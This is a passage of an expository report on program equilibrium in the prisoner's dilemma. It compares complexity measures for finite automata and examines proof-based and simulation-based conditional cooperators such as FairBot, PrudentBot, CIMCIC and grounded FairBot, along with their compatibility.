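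We could also penalize the transitions a machine actually makes. Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated an evolving population of automata in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The population started out hostile and came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalized the size of the machines, but not when he penalized frequent switching between states. This is probably because two machines that cooperate steadily can stay in one state, so they avoid the penalty even if they have other states for punishing defection.

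Limiting the number of states, instead of penalizing each one, can even support cooperation. In a game with a known number of rounds, players with machines of unlimited size defect in every round in equilibrium. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that suitable limits on machine size allow equilibria with payoffs close to those of mutual cooperation.

### Leaving punishments out of the count

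Chen objects that Rubinstein's players don't think ahead. A player who deletes grim trigger's punishment invites the opponent to defect. In Chen's alternative, a **lean equilibrium**, players simplify their machines only if the resulting pair would still be a Nash equilibrium in payoffs. Two grim triggers form a lean equilibrium. A simpler machine would have only one state, and the only one-state machine that still earns 3 always cooperates, so the opponent could exploit it. Chen and Rubinstein both count states, but they get different answers because Chen's players simplify more cautiously.

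Chen also proposes two counts that leave out threat states, which a machine can never leave and which hold the opponent to the payoff for mutual defection. One counts the remaining states. The other counts the entries in the transition table that lead from one remaining state to another or back to itself. The table gives all four counts for the familiar machines, calculated for this report from the definitions.

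| | States | Arrows | States without threats | Table entries without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Tit for tat** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Always cooperating is simpler than grim trigger by the first two counts. The two tie by the third, and grim trigger is simpler by the fourth, because one of its two entries in state C leads to the threat and isn't counted. The second and fourth counts rank the machines in opposite orders, although both measure transitions. Under the third and fourth counts, a player gains nothing by deleting the punishment, and two grim triggers are in equilibrium even by Rubinstein and Abreu's standard.

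Chen gives a more general example. Two machines repeat a cycle of cooperating for some rounds and then defecting for some, and they permanently punish any deviation. If they cooperate for nine rounds and defect for one, each averages 2.8. This pair is an equilibrium in Rubinstein and Abreu's sense under both of Chen's counts, but not under the plain count of states, because each player could delete the unused punishment. With caution and a punishment that adds nothing to the count, even the payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 are possible again in a lean equilibrium.

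### When the machines evolve

In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1992) obtained almost the opposite of Rubinstein's result. As Volij explains, they looked for machines that a population can keep using when a few mutants appear. Their stable machines cooperate in almost every round, and permanent defection is not stable.

The difference comes from when complexity matters. Volij compares a three-state machine, which cooperates until the opponent has defected twice and then defects forever, with a two-state machine, which defects until the opponent cooperates and then cooperates forever. Both machines average 3 against the three-state machine, but two copies of the two-state machine never start cooperating and average 1. If 1% of the population uses the two-state machine and the rest use the three-state machine, the two-state users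 average 2.98 and the others average 3. Binmore and Samuelson compare these averages first and consider complexity only if they are equal, so the three-state machine wins however rare the two-state machine is.

Volij applies the standard definition of evolutionary stability instead, which counts complexity within each match. The two-state machine then earns the same payoff against the three-state one with fewer states, so it can invade. The only stable machine is always defect. Like the argument about arrows, the proof uses machines whose moves don't depend on their opponents'. Any larger machine in equilibrium with its copy has a twin of this kind, with the same number of states, that plays identically against it. The population can't keep the twin out, and always defect can exploit the twin. Volij concludes that the disagreement comes from the choice of solution concept, not from how heavily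 complexity is weighted.

The effect of preferring fewer states also depends on the game. Lee and Sabourian (2004), in *Complexity and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Negotiation*, note that in some repeated games this preference eliminates no payoffs. When players could bargain over a binding agreement between rounds, the same preference left only equilibria that were efficient, or nearly so in the long run, if the players were patient enough.

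### What a fixed model settles

Finite automata avoid the main difficulty with program length. No finite automaton can simulate all the others, so there are no interpreters and nobody can build a favourite strategy into the reference machine. The number of states also doesn't depend on notation. Lee and Sabourian cite a result by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford that the smallest machine for a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has distinct continuations after different histories. Tit for tat has two such continuations, one that starts by cooperating and one that starts by defecting.

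In all the results above, simplicity is something the players want for themselves, so it changes which machines are in equilibrium. Two designers who only need a focal point could count states without paying for them. Suppose they look for the smallest machine that eventually cooperates forever with its copy and eventually defects forever against always defect. As an illustration, we can find it by hand. One state isn't enough, since the machine has to be able to make both moves. With two states:

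- to keep cooperating with its copy, the machine must stay in C when the opponent cooperates;
- to keep defecting against always defect, it must stay in D when the opponent defects;
- it must start in C, since two copies that started in D would stay there;
- it must move from C to D when the opponent defects, or it would never punish always defect.

Only one entry in the table is still free, and its two possible values give tit for tat and grim trigger. These two strategies cooperate with each other, so it doesn't matter if the designers choose different ones. Together they form the stable class that the designers could not find among programs.

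It is stable only within this model, though. If a machine's move could depend directly on the opponent's last move as well as on its own state, tit for tat would need one state and grim trigger would still need two. Counting transitions would instead favour grim trigger, which has three to tit for tat's four. The tie-break is harmless in the repeated game because tit for tat and grim trigger cooperate with each other.

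In the one-shot program game, an automaton would have to read the opponent's description, one symbol at a time, instead of past moves. If descriptions list every state, the automaton could not be a CliqueBot. To accept a single text of *m* symbols and reject all others, it needs more than *m* states, and listing those states takes more than *m* symbols. Its own description is therefore always too long for it to distinguish from every other text.

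## Comparing cooperators by behaviour instead of code

Characters, bits, steps and states all measure how a program is built. We can instead define a conditional cooperator by what it does. FairBot cooperates exactly when its opponent provably cooperates with it. This one-line definition mentions no programming language, and no other definition as simple gives a conditional cooperator, so FairBot is the strongest candidate so far for a language-independent answer. But the definition takes provability as its basic notion, and if we start from simulation or text comparison, a different program is simplest.

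### Players defined by formulas

Provability logic adds one symbol to ordinary logic, the box □, which here means "it is provable in Peano arithmetic that". If *a* stands for "the opponent cooperates with me", FairBot is the formula □*a*. Barasz and colleagues study **modal agents**, players whose move against every opponent follows from a formula of this kind. Every statement about the opponent must be inside a box, so a modal agent responds to what is provable about its opponent and not directly to what is true. The formula may also refer to how the opponent treats simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's formula does with DefectBot.

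When a modal agent meets its copy, its formula refers to itself. Let *p* stand for "the agent cooperates with its copy". For FairBot, *p* is true exactly when □*p* is, which we write *p* ↔ □*p*. According to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, if *p* appears only inside boxes on the right, we can remove this circularity by replacing the right-hand side with a formula that contains no letters, called the fixed point. A fixed point might be □⊥, which means "arithmetic proves a contradiction". If we assume that arithmetic proves only true statements, □⊥ is false and the agent defects.

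Barasz and colleagues also show that the fixed point is unique up to provable equivalence. When two modal agents play each other, their moves therefore depend only on their formulas, whatever else their source code contains. Two of the co-authors wrote a program that computes these moves and used it to check the paper's results.

### Four formulas with one box

The simplest formulas that depend on the opponent have one box, with an optional "not" (¬) before it, after it, or both. We can test each of these four formulas against a copy of itself and against DefectBot. This enumeration is an illustration, not a published result.

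Against DefectBot, arithmetic proves that the opponent defects, and it doesn't prove that the opponent cooperates. So □¬*a* is true and □*a* is false, which gives all four moves in the last column of the table. Against a copy, each formula needs its own argument:

- **□*a*:** Here *p* ↔ □*p*, so arithmetic proves that if *p* is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, *p* is provable, and the agent cooperates.
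- **□¬*a*:** Here *p* ↔ □¬*p*. If arithmetic proved ¬*p*, then *p* would be true and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and the agent defects.
- **¬□*a*:** Here *p* ↔ ¬□*p*, so *p* is true exactly if it is unprovable, like the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A proof of *p* would make *p* false. So there is no proof, *p* is true, and the agent cooperates.
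- **¬□¬*a*:** Here ¬*p* ↔ □¬*p*. This is FairBot's equation with ¬*p* in place of *p*, so Löb's theorem makes ¬*p* provable, and the agent defects.

| Formula | The agent cooperates | Fixed point | Against its copy | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **□*a*** | if the opponent provably cooperates | ⊤ (true) | cooperates | defects |
| **□¬*a*** | if the opponent provably defects | □⊥ | defects | cooperates |
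| **¬□*a*** | unless the opponent provably cooperates | ¬□⊥ | cooperates | cooperates |
| **¬□¬*a*** | unless the opponent provably defects | ⊥ (false) | defects | defects |

The last formula is CupodBot. Only □*a*, which is FairBot, cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot. FairBot also meets the full definition of a conditional cooperator, because arithmetic never proves that a defector cooperates.

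FairBot is also the shortest conditional cooperator in this notation. It has two symbols, and the only shorter formulas that qualify as modal agents are the constants ⊤ and ⊥, which are CooperateBot and DefectBot. Logicians sometimes start from the diamond ◇, short for ¬□¬, instead of the box. FairBot is then ¬◇¬*a*, with four symbols. It is still the shortest conditional cooperator, since a check of all the shorter formulas, including the two-symbol CupodBot, found no others.

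### How many FairBots are there?

Several definitions that look different all describe FairBot. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives one, based on a suggestion by James Payor. An opponent betrays a player if it defects even though the player provably cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. A fair player never betrays anyone itself, because if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, it can also prove that the opponent won't betray it, and so it cooperates. Two fair players can prove this about each other, so both cooperate. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, but the proof that the definition is equivalent to FairBot's does.

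Another example is CIMCIC, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) introduced in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is easy to prove against a copy, because both halves of the implication are the same statement. With no limit on proof length, CIMCIC follows the same rule as FairBot (the derivation that follows is an illustration). If CIMCIC finds its proof, one can prove in arithmetic that the proof exists, and therefore that CIMCIC cooperates. Together with the implication, this proves that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, any proof that the opponent cooperates also proves the implication.

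The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every modal agent that cooperates with its copy, can't be exploited and mentions only *a* is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter working with the language model Claude found that the answer is yes if the formula has no box inside another box. The argument is short enough to check by hand.

Such a formula can depend on only three facts: whether arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates, whether it proves that the opponent defects, and whether it proves a contradiction. Since a contradiction would let arithmetic prove everything, there are four possible cases: arithmetic proves only cooperation, only defection, neither, or everything. An agent can cooperate or defect in each case, which makes 16 rules. A safe agent must defect when arithmetic proves only defection. It must also defect when arithmetic proves neither, because some opponents,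 such as the agent □⊥, always defect even though arithmetic can't prove it.

That leaves four rules. Two always defect in practice, since they cooperate only if arithmetic is inconsistent. A third cooperates if there is a proof of cooperation and arithmetic is consistent. For this agent to cooperate with its copy, arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that it can't, so only FairBot's rule remains.

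The agent □□*a* cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Like FairBot, it cooperates with its copy and can't be exploited, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against □□*a*. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, using Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic proved a contradiction, which this stronger system rules out by assumption. But □□*a* would cooperate with DefectBot if Peano arithmetic proved its own inconsistency. To rule that out, the stronger system would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

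So FairBot is still the shortest modal conditional cooperator, though not the only one. The designers also can't just choose the best-performing modal agent. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

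### A choice of vocabulary

There is a good argument for taking provability as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic as having a unique and unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Nobody chose □ to make a particular cooperator short, though a contest organiser might well choose a command for that purpose.

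But the box hides most of FairBot's code, such as the proof checker and the formal description of how programs run. The theory must also be "fixed", and which theory to fix is another choice. A FairBot that searches for proofs in the stronger system PrudentBot uses is a different agent, and the comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* lists it as a further exception to uniqueness.

Another commenter on that post prefers programs to formulas and proposes a Lisp-like language with a built-in command `prove`. The command must always halt with "true" or "false", and must never return "true" for an expression that evaluates to "false". A version that always returns "false" meets both conditions, and with it FairBot defects against everyone. So even with a one-word command, FairBot's behaviour depends on the implementation of `prove`.

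The vocabulary also can't express CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if arithmetic proves that they make the same move against every opponent, and they show that a modal agent must treat equivalent opponents alike. CliqueBot doesn't, because it defects against a program that computes the same function as CliqueBot but is written differently. FairBot is therefore the simplest in a comparison that excludes CliqueBot.

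The same kind of enumeration selects a different winner if we choose a different basic operation (again an illustration). Suppose the basic operation is to compare the opponent's text with the program's own. Two rules use the result, "cooperate if the texts match" and "cooperate if they differ". The second defects against its copy and cooperates with DefectBot, so the first, which is CliqueBot, wins.

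Suppose instead that the basic operation is to run the opponent. To make sure that it halts against its copy, the program makes a fixed move with a small probability ε. Otherwise it copies the opponent's move or does the opposite, so there are again four rules:

| Fixed move | Otherwise | Against its copy | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | copy | always cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |
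| **Cooperate** | do the opposite | cooperates about half the time | always cooperates |
| **Defect** | copy | always defects | always defects |
| **Defect** | do the opposite | cooperates about half the time | cooperates with probability 1 − ε |

Only the rule in the first row, grounded FairBot, is a conditional cooperator. Each of the three vocabularies has exactly one simplest winner, but each winner is a different program. Two designers who agree on a vocabulary, whether provability, text comparison or simulation, can arrive at the same idea. But they need a focal point to agree on the vocabulary, just as they needed one to agree on a reference machine.

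The winner also depends on what the designers want. Someone who thinks a good program should defect against CooperateBot can't use a formula that mentions only *a*. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and its formula depends on nothing else about them. PrudentBot can tell them apart because its formula also mentions how the opponent acts against DefectBot.

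### Do the designers need the same program?

If different programs cooperate with each other, their designers may not need to agree on a vocabulary. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. Let *A* be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* the reverse. By their definitions, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then implies that "*A* and *B*" is provable. The proof doesn't assume that the two programs are the same.

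The programs may be in different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, they cooperate if both systems include a common core in which this argument works. The systems can even contradict each other. A FairBot whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

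Oesterheld's 2022 note extends this to programs that work by different methods. It shows that any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperate and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot is compatible with none of them. The proof for CIMCIC and grounded FairBot takes only a few lines:

1. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move.
2. So if CIMCIC cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, and this is provable from grounded FairBot's code.
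3. This is the implication that CIMCIC needs to prove, so CIMCIC cooperates.
4. Grounded FairBot therefore cooperates as well.

PrudentBot needs the modification because grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent always defects against DefectBot, so it defects against grounded FairBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.99, it cooperates with a grounded FairBot whose ε is 0.01, but not with one whose ε is 0.05. Since ε can be at most 2/3 in equilibrium, setting θ to 1/3 lets PrudentBot cooperate with every grounded FairBot, but makes its test less strict.

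The theorem also assumes the usual conventions about halting and access to one's own source code. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length, although these can change the outcome for PrudentBot. The proof system also has to reason about random programs, so Oesterheld models grounded FairBot as a program that reads a sequence of random bits. If ε is 1/2^*n*, it cooperates outright when the first *n* bits are all 0, and the proofs only need to distinguish that case from the rest. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that in practice it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. Grounded FairBot can still run such an opponent.

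Even so, this is the most useful result for the designers so far, because one can choose a proof-based program and the other a simulation-based one without losing anything. But the theorem covers only a list of programs, not every conditional cooperator that avoids comparing texts. PrudentBot and □□*a* are conditional cooperators that don't depend on how their opponent's code is written, yet they defect against each other. A PrudentBot with an even stronger proof system would cooperate with □□*a*, but for any fixed system, an agent with enough boxes fails its test (this extends the commenter's example). The designers are therefore safe if they pick from Oesterheld's list, but may not be if each independently invents a robust cooperator.

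### Does compatibility depend on the language?

Compatibility survives renaming, which can reverse any ranking by length. FairBot and grounded FairBot still cooperate, whichever now has the shorter name.

The programs still need a shared execution environment. A FairBot in JavaScript can't prove anything about a Scheme opponent without a formal description of Scheme, and grounded FairBot can't run that opponent without a Scheme interpreter. A shared environment is easier to arrange than agreement on a reference machine, because the organiser has to define how submitted programs run before any match can be played. The designers can then rely on that definition even if they disagree about which language is simplest.

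Describing the compatible class is harder than listing its members. The programs on Oesterheld's list all seem to respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than its text, but it isn't obvious what counts as behaviour. In the interview, Filan pointed out that two CliqueBots with their conditions in a different order behave differently, because each cooperates only with its own text. A program that treats them differently may therefore be responding to their behaviour. Filan suggested comparing programs only by how they act towards impartial programs, but this requires knowing which programs are impartial. He thought a recursive definition might work if it started from one simple program.

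Cooper and colleagues recursively define a program as **simulationist** if it uses its opponent only by running it, and only against programs from the match itself or other simulationist programs. DefectBot qualifies because it never uses its opponent. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot therefore qualifies too, and so does grounded FairBot.

The restriction on test opponents is necessary, as the following example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose *T* is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's text contains a comment. Grounded FairBot usually copies *T*'s move, so by running it against *T*, we would be indirectly checking grounded FairBot's own text for a comment.

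On a strict reading, the definition of "simulationist" also depends on the environment, because it assumes an operation, `apply`, that runs a program on chosen inputs. In a language without one, grounded FairBot has to carry its own interpreter and read the opponent's text to run it. Its moves would be the same, but a strict reader could say it is no longer simulationist. FairBot is never simulationist, because it reasons about the opponent's code. Grounded FairBot isn't a modal agent, because it copies what the opponent does whether or not anyone can prove it. So neither definition covers both programs, although they cooperate with each other.

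The broader notion of behavioural equivalence covers both if we ignore randomness, but it doesn't tell us which programs are safe. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, because JustBot proves that the program cooperates with FairBot and so cooperates, while the program defects. If we allow every opponent, FairBot is a conditional cooperator and JustBot isn't, even though they are behaviourally equivalent. JustBot is safe only if we exclude opponents that compare texts.

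*A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows how easily an analysis of behaviour can come to depend on how the code is written. It proposes a program meant to avoid long chains of simulations by checking whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that it cooperates when it believes its opponent will. The program replaces every call of the form `opponent(self)` in the opponent's code with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code can still defect. Grounded FairBot passes. But if its code sets `dummy = opponent` and then calls `dummy(self)`, the edit misses the call, although the bot behaves the same way. The contest would have to forbid such renaming. The checker also defects against its own copy, because the copy contains no call to replace.

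The post's other counterexample is BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the opponent's move, or defects if the opponent hasn't finished by then. The checker classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates, but if the checker takes more than a second to decide, BudgetBot defects. On a faster computer, the same two programs could both cooperate, so BudgetBot's behaviour depends both on its code and on the computer's speed.

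Robustness means, roughly, that a harmless change to one program shouldn't ruin the outcome. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that it still has no agreed formal definition because which changes are harmless probably depends on the game. He wasn't sure, for instance, how a program should respond to a partner that cooperates 95% of the time. Grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 would cooperate with that partner about 95% of the time, while FairBot would always defect because it can't prove that the partner will cooperate.
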